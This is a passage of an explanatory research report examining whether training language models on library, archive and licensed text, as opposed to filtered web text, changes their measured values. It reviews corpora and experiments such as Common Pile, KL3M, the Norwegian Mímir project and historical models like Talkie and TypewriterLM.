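# Whether curated institutional corpora change model values compared with web-scraped text

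## Institutional corpora, web text and what is meant by a model's values

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, most of which, for most models, comes from public web pages. Libraries, archives and some developers have been assembling alternatives from books, newspapers, government records and scientific papers. Their reasons include copyright and record-keeping. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, argue that library collections would widen the range of training text and make its origins easier to trace. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, much the same team (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) writes of improving AI's "digital diet" and notes that what a model learns first influences its behaviour as well as its performance.

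A text's provenance covers who wrote, selected, published and released it, when, and under what terms. It is disputed whether provenance affects what a model tends to do and say, and any change might not be an improvement.

### How developers build a model

Developers train a model in stages, using different text at each one, and most do not publish what that text was. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only three gave the make-up of their pretraining text by domain. None of the 27 releases that offer a model's weights but little else did so. One of the three is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the text used throughout its training.

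Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model is given a stretch of ordinary text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word, with about 1.25 tokens per English word). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token becomes slightly more probable. Nobody marks which passages are true or decent. Olmo 3's pretraining mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens. General web pages made up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%.

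Midtraining comes next. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on the previous Olmo generation, describes it as further training on a smaller, higher-quality mix, in steps that shrink as the stage goes on. Olmo 3's midtraining mix had 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic, meaning developers generated the text instead of collecting it. About 14% of the mix consisted of instructions with answers and of step-by-step reasoning, some of it produced by other companies' models. A short extra stage of training on long documents then completes what researchers call the base model.

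A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer it or add five more questions, depending on what sort of document the question seems to come from. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Olmo team first trained the model to imitate example conversations, then trained it on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers on practice tasks. Olmo 3 was trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text even before post-training, so its base model is not purely a product of web pages and papers.

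### Web-scraped text

Common Crawl is a nonprofit organisation that regularly crawls and archives billions of web pages (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). In the university lecture slides *Data, Data, and Data*, Held puts the archive at about a hundred trillion tokens and calls most of it garbage or worse. Developers therefore filter it, and several filtered versions have become standard training sets. Held lists RefinedWeb and FineWeb as filtered by hand-written rules, and DCLM as relying on a classifier, a small model that scores each document.

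The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, garbled pages and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original documents. The classifier that ranked the surviving documents was trained on examples of good text that included WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. Web text of this kind has therefore also been heavily selected, but by software and with a different aim from a librarian's.

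### Two institutional corpora

An institutional corpus is a collection that a library, archive, publisher, court, parliament or similar body has selected and holds. Institutional Books, released by a group at the Harvard Law School Library, contains 983,004 public-domain volumes with 242 billion tokens. Google scanned them in a project with Harvard Library that began in 2006. About a third of the volumes in the wider collection have no usable date, and almost nine in ten of the rest appeared between 1820 and 1920. English accounts for 44% of the tokens, German for 17% and French for 14%. Language and literature is the largest subject, with 24% of the volumes, followed by law; philosophy, psychology and religion; and science.

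A million books, each included once, would make up about 4% of a pretraining mix the size of Olmo 3's. The Olmo team's rule of thumb was that valuable but small sources may have no effect in pretraining and are better saved for midtraining.

Institutional Newspapers is smaller still. The same Harvard group and Boston Public Library extracted its 16.3 billion tokens from 1,473,635 scans of newspapers dated 1795 to 1930. Roughly a third of the tokens are advertisements. The rest, going by Boston Public Library's description of such papers, includes political debates, sporting victories, births, deaths and letters to the editor. Both corpora were transcribed by machine. The books average about 88 out of 100 on two automatic quality scores, with a wide spread. For the newspapers, the team used a vision-language model, which sometimes filled in letters missing from damaged pages. These guesses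 were often right, but they mean that some words in the corpus were supplied by a 2026 model rather than read from the page. The Harvard books were part of the training data for Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1931.

### Permission, editing and good values

People who argue for using institutional text tend to conflate whether a document's owner allows its use, whether someone edited it carefully, and whether it expresses good values. A document can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

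The New York Times has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company trained on its articles without permission. If the allegation is right, those articles were carefully edited and unlicensed. An openly licensed blog post can be the reverse, free to use and never touched by an editor. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026), in *Common Corpus*, built a collection of about two trillion tokens restricted to text that is out of copyright or under an open licence. They ran toxicity filtering on the public-domain part all the same, which would have been wasted effort if free text were harmless text. (Public-domain text, strictly, needs no licence at all. Harvard nonetheless attached noncommercial terms to the first release of its books.)

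The Harvard books show that edited text can still express prejudice. Publishers edited the books, librarians selected them, and they are in the public domain in the United States, but their compilers warn users to expect racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. The notes to the newspaper collection include the same warning, and add that collecting is not always neutral and that the collection was not assembled to give a balanced view of any topic.

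### What comes bundled with a source

A developer who swaps one source for another changes many things at once. The table compares the two Harvard collections with the filtered web text in Olmo 3.

| Property | Institutional Books and Institutional Newspapers | Filtered web text in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mostly 1820–1920; the newspapers stop in 1930 | Pages crawled up to the end of 2024 |
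| Genre | Books, news reports, advertisements | Web pages, with science and software upweighted |
| Authors | People whom a publisher or newspaper chose to print, mostly in Western European languages | Anyone who put up a page in English |
| Editorial selection | Publishers first, librarians later | Spam rules, removal of duplicates, a quality classifier |
| Cleanness of transcription | Machine reading of scans, with errors | Text extracted from page code, with repeated headers and footers mostly cut |
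| Text about AI | Practically none | News, fiction and argument about AI, including the chatbot years |

Suppose a laboratory trains a matched pair of models, with the same architecture and training compute, one on Boston newspapers and the other on an equal quantity of FineWeb. The newspaper model gives disapproving answers more often when asked whether married women should work outside the home. The library's curation could explain the difference, but so could the period, since the papers stop in 1930, or the advertising that makes up a third of their text. Transcription errors may also have left the model worse at understanding the question. These possible causes are confounded, so the experiment can't show which one produced the difference. A third model, trained on newspapers from the 2020s, would help isolate the effect of the period, but recent newspapers contain many stories about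 AI, so it would change two properties at once.

Comparing models already on the market is even worse, because they also differ in architecture and post-training. The disclosure audit also found that developers seldom disclose what data their models were trained on.

### What counts as a value

This report uses "values" to mean patterns in what a model does and says, without claiming that the model has inner convictions. A disposition is a tendency to choose one kind of action or answer over another across many prompts, such as reporting a mistake instead of hiding it. A worldview is the pattern of political, moral and social positions that a model's answers express. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Researchers measure these in several ways, all of them flawed.

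In forced choice, the researcher offers fixed options and records which one the model picks, or how much probability it gives to "A" and to "B". The results are easy to compare between models, but they depend on how the options are presented. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a test in which reversing the order of the options moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, though in a small model. In yes-or-no tasks, *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" in every model tested. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) gave ten models the 62 propositions of a popular online politics test and found that instructing them to pick a side also substantively changed their responses.

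A questionnaire combines the answers to several such items into a position. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) observes that studies of model values often borrow surveys written for people. Combining the answers assumes that the respondent's views stay the same when the wording changes, and that the respondent does not simply agree with every statement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) lists this tendency to agree among the risks of agree-or-disagree formats. Some questionnaires are also poor instruments. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) rejects that same politics test as badly documented and unscientific, and uses the World Values Survey, an academic instrument, instead.

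Questionnaires work especially badly on base models, even though the effects of pretraining text ought to be easiest to see there. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from a United States census survey to 43 models, which favoured whichever answer was labelled "A". Averaged over every possible answer order, the base models' choices were close to random, whatever their size or training data. The likely reason is that a base model has learned to continue documents by every kind of author, and a questionnaire alone doesn't indicate which author is filling it in. These models were from the GPT-2 to GPT-4 era, but the problem has persisted. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) cites 2026 work by Labat and colleagues in which base models' answers varied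 too much with phrasing for a survey to be usable. Matching survey answers from two base models trained on different corpora are therefore very weak evidence that the corpora had the same effect.

There are two partial ways round this. The first is to put many answered questions in the prompt before the one of interest. According to *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), this concentrates the model's reply on "yes" or "no" where plain asking does not, and so permits a comparison of base and post-trained versions. It tests how the model predicts a particular person's answer, which is a step removed from any view of its own. The other, which Lerner and Yvon use, dispenses with questions and measures perplexity, the degree to which a text surprises a model:

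PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t))

P(t) is the probability the model gives to the whole text t, and L is the number of tokens in it. The study found that texts by far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than texts by social-democratic parties across ten models and 37 languages. Perplexity can be measured both before and after post-training. But low perplexity shows familiarity with a way of writing, and a model can predict a manifesto well without tending to argue for it. The measure would also work poorly for models trained on historical corpora, since a model trained on newspapers from before 1931 would probably give high perplexity to texts by every modern party.

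Free text is closer to ordinary use. The researcher asks the model for an essay or a letter and then judges which side it takes. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes IssueBench, which does this on a large scale with realistic requests for writing help. The results show leanings that differ by issue and persist across models. The paper also notes that open and closed questions can give different results for the same model. The weakness of free text is that large studies need another model to do the judging, and that model's errors and leanings affect the results.

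Toxicity scores come from a classifier that estimates how insulting or hateful a passage is. The classifier is practical to run on millions of outputs, but it responds largely to wording. This is a serious defect for old library text, because a courteous Victorian essay against votes for women could score low, while an angry reply to it, or a historian quoting a slur, could score high.

Refusals are hard to count when a model neither complies nor declines. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the models refused outright in only 6% of cases when they were not forced to choose, but some of their other replies also took no side. The category hardly applies to base models, because continuing a prompt with unrelated text is not a refusal in any useful sense.

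### Three claims to test

The belief that institutional text makes for better-behaved models contains three claims, each needing its own evidence.

1. The source of the text changes a model's values at all. The test is a matched pair whose answers differ by more than a reordering of the options, or a second training run on the same text, would produce.

2. Institutional text changes them for the better. Someone has to say in advance what "better" means, and the comparison should be with well-filtered web text, since hardly anyone trains on the raw crawl. Given what is in the Harvard books, a change for the worse is a live possibility.

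3. The change survives in the finished assistant. Both models must go through identical post-training before anyone measures them again. An effect that shows up in the base model and vanishes at this point would matter to researchers and to people who build on base models, but not to someone typing into a chatbot.

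## Models trained on licensed and openly licensed modern text

Much of the public case for licensed training text is about law and markets, not how a model behaves. The headline of TechRadar's *'Unlicensed, unrestricted AI training could destroy the ecosystem for books'* (August 2026) quotes a warning from the Authors Guild, which represents American writers. *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' body, disputes the fair-use defence that AI companies have raised in most of the 100 or so copyright suits against them. Even if these arguments are entirely correct, a model trained on licensed text might not be any more honest, or any less prejudiced, than one trained on unlicensed text.

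Developers who build on such text also talk mainly about the law. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, describe a corpus of mostly American government and court documents, chosen to minimise the risk of a lawsuit. They also make the moral argument that anyone who wants AI to embody human values must build it within "our shared legal and ethical frameworks", but this concerns the developer's conduct rather than the model's values. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, likewise use "ethical" in connection with consent and creators' rights, and Langlais and colleagues put "ethical data" in the title of their paper on Common Corpus. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe the language models of a Swiss project led from EPFL and ETH Zurich as "open and compliant", where "compliant" again refers to the rules the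 developers followed.

Other claims concern quality. Daniel Katz, one of KL3M's creators, called its legal dataset "much better and more focused and relevant" than the likes of Reddit, in Legal IT Insider's *273 Ventures launches first large-scale legal dataset for building compliant AI models*. TechRadar puts Anthropic's industrial-scale buying and scanning of printed books down to a similar judgement, that books are better written than most of what is online. (Buying a book is not the same as licensing it, so a developer can hold this view about quality and have no interest in permission.)

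The most direct claim about behaviour comes from the company that made KL3M. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that vets how developers obtain their training data, certified the model in 2024. Silicon Republic's *New AI model gets 'fairly trained' licence from non-profit* reported the company's testable claim that the model avoided "toxicity" issues as well as copyright ones.

### The Common Pile

The Common Pile is a collection of about eight terabytes of English text in the public domain or under an open licence. Its 30 sources include plenty of institutional material, such as British parliamentary debates since 1918, American court decisions, patents, and library books from before 1929. They also include Stack Exchange answers, chat logs from the Ubuntu software community, and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. Kandpal and colleagues also searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages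 with a Creative Commons marker, and checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand. An open licence therefore doesn't distinguish institutional text from web text. The team also ran toxicity classifiers over the text before training, so its models learned from a filtered version of the openly licensed text.

The Common Pile team's controlled experiment comes close to the matched pair needed to test the effect of provenance. The team trained seven models with the same architecture and settings, each with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. One model used the filtered Common Pile, which the team calls the Comma dataset. Three used Common Corpus, KL3M and the Open License Corpus, which were earlier attempts at legally clean text. The other three used the Pile, an older mixed collection, and two web corpora, the lightly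 filtered OSCAR and the well-filtered FineWeb.

The Comma model beat the models trained on three other legally clean corpora on every benchmark. The FineWeb model scored highest on most benchmarks, though Comma came first on two tests of scientific and academic knowledge. Comma did significantly worse than the models trained on the Pile and both web corpora on three tests of everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that one of these tests, HellaSwag, depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. People also use this kind of writing to give advice, complain about relatives and explain how guests should behave. Its absence might therefore affect a model's dispositions as well as its common sense, but multiple-choice scores can't show the direction of such an effect.

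All the benchmarks in this experiment measure knowledge or reasoning. SocialIQA comes closest to measuring a social disposition, but it tests whether a model can predict what people in everyday situations are likely to feel or do next, and a manipulative model could do that well. The seven models differ in very little besides their training text, so testing them on questions about politics, honesty or prejudice would have given valuable evidence on the first claim, that the source of the text changes a model's values at all.

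Kandpal and colleagues then trained two larger models with seven billion parameters each, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. Comma v0.1-1T beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Llama 1 and MPT-7B, on more than half of the tests. Comma v0.1-2T was competitive with Llama 2, an OLMo model and DeepSeek's early model, even though its training repeated some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, was better than either on most tests. These evaluations added programming but still left out toxicity, bias, refusals and political views. The results do show that a developer can now build a serviceable small model without unlicensed text. The team has released both models and their training data, so other researchers can run the missing tests.

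### Common Corpus and the Pleias models

Common Corpus is broader in language and period. Its two trillion tokens include 407 billion from government, legal and financial documents and 283 billion from program code. The rest includes scientific papers, Wikipedia, and large collections of digitised books and newspapers, many from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb and found that less than 2% of pages overlapped. Its legal status is in dispute. Bommarito and colleagues say that a cursory look turned up a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed content, and Kandpal and colleagues distrust the licence records of one of its main scientific sources.

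Pleias, the French company behind the corpus, trained two models on it, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters. Langlais and colleagues compared them with small models from the Gemma 3, XGLM, BLOOM and OLMo families on three multilingual tests, which covered grammar, choosing a story's ending, and matching causes with effects. The smaller Pleias model scored highest in its group on grammar, with 0.774 against 0.762 for the smallest Gemma 3. On story endings, the two Pleias models scored 0.509 and 0.526, where guessing would score 0.5. None of these tests measures values. Models this weak would also be poor subjects for a test of values, because their answers on topics such as immigration or lying will be noisy, and the noise could hide a real effect of the training text.

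Much of Langlais and colleagues' public-domain text comes from periodicals and books at least 80 years old, and they write that training on such material unfiltered would reproduce harmful language. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) built the filter, which they describe in *Toxicity of the Commons*. They first tried an existing toxicity classifier designed for modern web text, but it failed. It gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". Word lists would have done no better, because in one newspaper collection "bitch" always meant a female animal.

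So the team made their own. People scored about fifteen passages, and the team used these to adjust its instructions to Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, which then scored two million passages from 13 heritage collections. Llama rated each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of bias: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. The great majority of passages scored zero. Violence was the most common problem, partly because Llama flagged almost any description of a violent event. For each kind of bias, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above zero. No more than 3% of passages received the top score in any category.

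Those rates are evidence against both the assumption that institutional text is clean and the fear that old text is full of hatred. However, they depend on one model's classification of old text, supported by very few human judgements.

How passages are treated after scoring matters more for a model's values. Arnett and colleagues trained a small, fast classifier called Celadon on Llama's scores and proposed three treatments based on the sum of a passage's five scores. A passage with a total of 3 or less stays unchanged, unless the total comes from a single score of 3. In that case, or if the total is 4 to 6, Llama writes a content warning for the passage. If the total is 7 or more, Llama rewrites the passage in a "detoxified" form.

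An 1890 newspaper column that calmly states that one race is less intelligent than another would score a 2 under the scoring guide, because it expresses clear bias without aggression. If the column contains nothing else objectionable, it stays in the corpus with no warning. Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds because public-domain text is scarce and they wanted to keep its historical character. That choice is reasonable, but it means the filter removes abusive language much more reliably than prejudiced views stated calmly.

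The warnings and rewritten passages also make it hard to attribute a model's values to the library's texts. The team instructed Llama to explain why a passage might be toxic, using cultural, ethical, legal or moral arguments, and expected these explanations to help align the final model. A model trained on text treated this way would learn from nineteenth-century authors and also from the moral commentary of a 2024 chatbot, and that commentary could explain any tolerant answers it gave.

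The filter would also complicate any fair comparison with web text. Langlais and colleagues note that Celadon may not work on web corpora without adaptation, while the web classifier performed badly on old books. Using one filter for both corpora will clean one worse than the other, but using a separate filter for each introduces a second difference between the models. Arnett and colleagues tested only whether Celadon agreed with Llama's scores, which it did with a weighted accuracy of 70–75% on each dimension. They didn't train a language model on the treated text, so they hadn't shown that the filter improves a model's behaviour.

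### KL3M, phi-1.5 and the claim of low toxicity

The KL3M corpus holds over 132 million documents from 16 sources, and its ready-to-train snapshot contains 579.8 billion tokens. Bommarito and colleagues include a document if it was never under copyright, has entered the public domain, or has a licence permissive enough for developers to train on it. These rules exclude Wikipedia, whose licence requires credit to authors and the same terms for anything derived from it. They also led the team to use the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* instead of a recent one. Strict copyright rules tilt a corpus towards government prose and older texts, and both could affect a model's outlook, regardless of whether anyone consented to the training.

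The first KL3M model has only 170 million parameters. Its model card, ALEA Institute's *kl3m-170m Model*, lists "Empirically lower toxicity and bias" among its key features. The card's figures are perplexity scores (19.58 on Wikipedia, 11.20 on news articles and 2.31 on legal text), which do not measure toxicity. ALEA Institute's card for another KL3M model links the toxicity claim to a separate test repository.

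Even if the claim is true, it is hard to interpret, as the model card's examples show. Given the words "Under this", the model produced three continuations, all beginning "Under this proposed rule". Given "Governing Law", it wrote contract clauses. A model that continues prompts as regulations or contracts will seldom insult anyone, so a toxicity classifier will score it well. That score reflects the genre of the text and doesn't show how the model would discuss, say, a neighbour's religion, if it can hold a conversation at all.

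Model size is another confound. Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a 2024 study of toxic output in many languages, found that within a family of base models, toxicity rose with the number of parameters, up to a point. This is probably because bigger models learn more of the toxicity in their training text. Models trained on openly licensed text tend to be small because such text is scarce, so comparing one with a much larger web-trained model will overstate the benefit of its training text. A fair test of KL3M would use a web-trained model of equal size and prompts that a model can't answer with legal boilerplate.

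An earlier result has similar problems. In 2023, Microsoft researchers reported that phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained mostly on textbook-style prose, produced less toxic text than larger web-trained models, and they credited the absence of web data. The larger models had about seven billion parameters, a kind of mismatch that the Ai2 finding gives reason to distrust. More importantly, another language model had written nearly all of the textbook-style prose, so phi-1.5 could have learned a chatbot's politeness and caution from it. The result was interesting for synthetic data at the time, but it is very weak evidence about the effects of training on library or publisher collections.

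### The Mímir project

The most thorough experiment with licensed text comes from Norway. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers and authors asked the government for compensation if developers used their members' work. The culture ministry asked the National Library to find out how valuable that work was for training language models. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the project, called Mímir, which the library carried out with two universities. The library had digitised nearly every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. The rights holders consented to the study, so the added text was both institutional and used with permission.

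The team assembled two collections. The base version held 40.1 billion words of web text, Wikipedia, code, government reports, and books and newspapers that were out of copyright or free to use. The extended version held 82.1 billion words, including 18.1 billion from protected books and 9.1 billion from protected newspapers. These books and newspapers make up only about 27 billion of the 42 billion extra words. The rest is mainly more web text, code, Wikipedia and old English-language books, which the team added to keep the proportion of each language constant. The main comparison therefore mixes the effect of protected text with the effect of more text of other kinds.

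de la Rosa and colleagues trained 17 models with seven billion parameters each. Four were core models: one on each collection from scratch, and one on each starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. Nine more took the base model trained from scratch and continued its training for 10,000 steps on one type of protected text, such as fiction or newspapers. The last four were the core models after a short post-training on nearly 5,000 instructions with answers. All of them then sat 28 Norwegian tasks grouped into nine skills.

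The extended model, trained from scratch, scored 6.7% higher overall than the base model. The table gives results for each type of text, with percentages calculated from the paper's detailed scores.

| Protected text added to the base model | Change in overall score | Fairness and truthfulness (base model: 53.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% | 53.9 |
| Newspapers | +6.4% | 48.0 |
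| Books originally in Norwegian, and newspapers | +5.5% | 54.4 |
| All books and newspapers | +5.2% | 53.1 |
| Books originally in Norwegian | +3.4% | 55.4 |
| Nonfiction books | +3.2% | 56.5 |
| All books | +3.2% | 55.2 |
| Translated books | −1.1% | 48.2 |
| Fiction books | −1.4% | 48.0 |

Newspapers helped most with Norwegian grammar and idiom and with translation. Fiction lowered the total but made the model's own writing more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues suspect that their tasks were poorly suited to measuring fiction's benefits. The experiment has no control model trained for 10,000 further steps on the base text, so some of each gain may come from longer training, but the rows can still be compared with one another.

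Eight of the nine skills concern competence. The ninth, fairness and truthfulness, combines a new test of bias (covering race, religion, gender, age and occupation, among other traits) with a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on this skill differ by more than eight points across types of text. Newspapers were among the best additions for overall skill but lowered this score by about five and a half points from the base, while nonfiction books raised it by three. If those differences are real, text that makes a model more capable can also make it less fair or less truthful, and two kinds of carefully edited, licensed text can have opposite effects on this score.

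There are good reasons to doubt that these differences are real, or at least that they concern values. The truthfulness test largely measures knowledge, so nonfiction might raise the combined score by teaching facts without changing prejudice. The combined score can't separate the two, although the project's repository contains the results for each task. The results for the core models are also inconsistent. Protected text lowered the score from 53.5 to 51.0 for the models trained from scratch, but raised it from 51.3 to 54.6 for those that started from Mistral. Another ranking of the same four models in the paper, calculated by a different method, reverses the order within both pairs. The team trained each configuration only once and kept the best result over several prompts, which adds noise. Mistral 7B scored 64.9 before any of this Norwegian training, higher than all 17 models.

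The gains in skill were also fragile. Among the models trained from scratch, instruction training cut the extended collection's advantage from 6.7% to 2.9%. Between the two models that started from Mistral, the advantage was 0.6%. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the amount of text may matter more than its quality or licence, or that Mistral had already learned from similar material. Either explanation would weaken the case that licensed text is irreplaceable. On fairness and truthfulness, instruction training widened the gaps instead, leaving the extended model 4.5 points behind the base model when trained from scratch and 4.1 points ahead when started from Mistral. Each result comes from one run, and the score combines bias and truthfulness, which is a reason to repeat the measurement with the two scored separately.

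Repeating it on the original models would require the cooperation of de la Rosa and colleagues, who kept the models trained on protected text private from the start. When they shared their findings, some rights holders also demanded that the agreements covering the base collection be reinterpreted, and the team withdrew about a billion words of newspapers before releasing a reduced version.

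## Models trained only on historical library and archive text

The models built on licensed and openly licensed text mix library material with modern sources, and their developers mostly tested them for competence. Researchers who build historical language models instead train them from scratch on documents printed before a fixed date, nearly all of which survive because a library or archive kept them. They mainly want a model with no knowledge of later events, so that they can test forecasting or study the past without hindsight. These models also provide the closest evidence available of how library text alone affects a model, and some of them produce statements about race and women that few librarians would now endorse.

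### Talkie and its web-trained twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because American copyright has expired on works from 1930 and earlier. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, and was collected with help from the Internet Archive, the Common Pile and the Harvard group behind Institutional Books. The chat model's name, talkie-1930, is a little misleading because 1930 is only the cutoff, as Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out. The model's answers may draw as much on Victorian sermons as on newspapers of the 1920s.

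The team also trained a twin of this large model on FineWeb, the filtered web corpus, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on average on standard tests, but many of the questions assume knowledge from after 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on core language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different range of subjects explain the remaining difference.

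Transcription quality greatly affects how well a model trained on historical text performs. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so every word of Talkie's corpus had to be transcribed from a physical page. In a controlled experiment, Levine and colleagues trained models on two versions of the same old texts, one transcribed by conventional character-recognition software and the other by people. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the software's version reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on the human version. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Newer vision-language models, the kind that transcribed Harvard's newspaper collection, read difficult pages more accurately, but the team found that they also inserted modern facts. The team is now developing its own transcription system for historical text.

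The team filtered the corpus with a classifier for anachronistic word sequences, but some modern facts remained. An earlier version of Talkie with seven billion parameters had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents, or from introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books. Editors may also use introductions to apologise for an author's prejudices, so the leaked pages may have contained modern attitudes as well as modern facts.

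Every modern model has learned either from web pages or from the output of a model that did. Levine and colleagues ask how far this has shaped and constrained these models, and how much of what researchers believe about language models reflects this one dataset. They hope that comparing models trained on different sources will show where personas and dispositions come from, but they report no measurements of either model's values.

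The chat version of Talkie would be a poor instrument for such measurements because, unlike the base model, it was trained with help from modern language models. The team began with questions and answers extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's replies, which raised the average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of training used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues concede that AI feedback shapes the model's behaviour anachronistically. The smaller version, for example, spoke in listicles afterwards.

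### TypewriterLM and Ranke-4B

TypewriterLM has a narrower corpus and stricter post-training. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of English dated between 1700 and 1913. Institutional Books supplies 97.68% of the corpus, so nearly all the text comes from one university's library. Most of the rest is British Library books, parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and records of Old Bailey trials. The team removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes and web addresses, which were all added later.

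Historical models usually pick up modern habits in post-training, because the example conversations come from living people or current chatbots. Luo and colleagues dealt with this by restricting vocabulary. Every word and number in an example answer had to appear in the pre-1913 passage it drew on, except for a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program discarded any answer that broke the rule. Claude Opus then wrote a question to fit each answer, and people reviewed the results. The team added 30 longer dialogues to the resulting 1,000 examples, half from old catechisms and literary exchanges and half from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864. For a second version of the model, the team taught its own base model to write the questions and assembled 287,860 question-answer pairs.

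The rule excludes modern words much more reliably than modern opinions. A sentence using only words from an 1880s book can express a view that the book's author would have rejected. A language model also ranked the candidate answers for quality and usability, and its rankings may have favoured some period views over others. Even so, the method keeps out far more modern influence than Talkie's does. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, a historical model tuned on unrestricted modern answers. The restriction therefore didn't ruin TypewriterLM as an assistant, though GPT-1900 is less than half its size.

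Leaks occurred here too, and the team traced two of them. TypewriterLM could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 because library catalogues date a periodical by the year the series began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 had passed the filter. When the team asked about 1,168 events after the cutoff, the model showed real knowledge of at most 0.6% of them. That is limited reassurance, because even the better version recalled only 6.2% of events from before the cutoff under the stricter scoring, which also required the right year. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked in as well. A volume that discusses the Civil Rights Act, for example, probably takes some position on segregation. They add that such leaks are hard to detect because someone has to elicit and judge specific answers.

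Another experiment shows that a model's score can depend on whether questions are in modern or period English. Claude rewrote 2,048 common-sense questions about timeless matters such as cooking, fishing and family life in the prose of about 1800. TypewriterLM scored 36.2% on the modern wording and 40.0% on the old, while Qwen3-4B, a modern web-trained model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A values questionnaire in today's English would therefore put the historical model at a disadvantage regardless of its values, and one in period English would do the same to an otherwise identical web-trained model. The safest approach is to use both wordings and trust only differences that appear in both.

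Ranke-4B is a family of four-billion-parameter models from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, who used 80 billion tokens of historical text for training. The models have different training cutoffs, which daily.dev lists as 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, so researchers could ask them all the same question and see whether the answers change with the cutoff. The project also plans a "responsible access framework" for sensitive historical content, which suggests that the team expects the models to produce some.

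### Survey questions put to Talkie

The most systematic look at Talkie's moral views is a psychology paper, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied what happens when people today talk to a model from the past, which required moral questions that made sense in both periods. They searched several hundred old survey wordings and kept 12, eight from Gallup polls first run between 1936 and 1969 and four from the General Social Survey, an American survey that began in 1972. Each question had to call for a judgement instead of a fact and be intelligible to a model with no information from after 1930.

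They then turned each question into an unfinished sentence with no moral word in it. In 1969, for example, Gallup had asked whether it was wrong for a man and a woman to have relations before marriage. The new version named only the act and ended at "is", so the model had to supply the moral judgment. This format suits a base model better than a questionnaire does, but the wording took some trial and error. Talkie completed one sentence about ending a pregnancy as if it referred to childbirth until the team added the word "deliberately".

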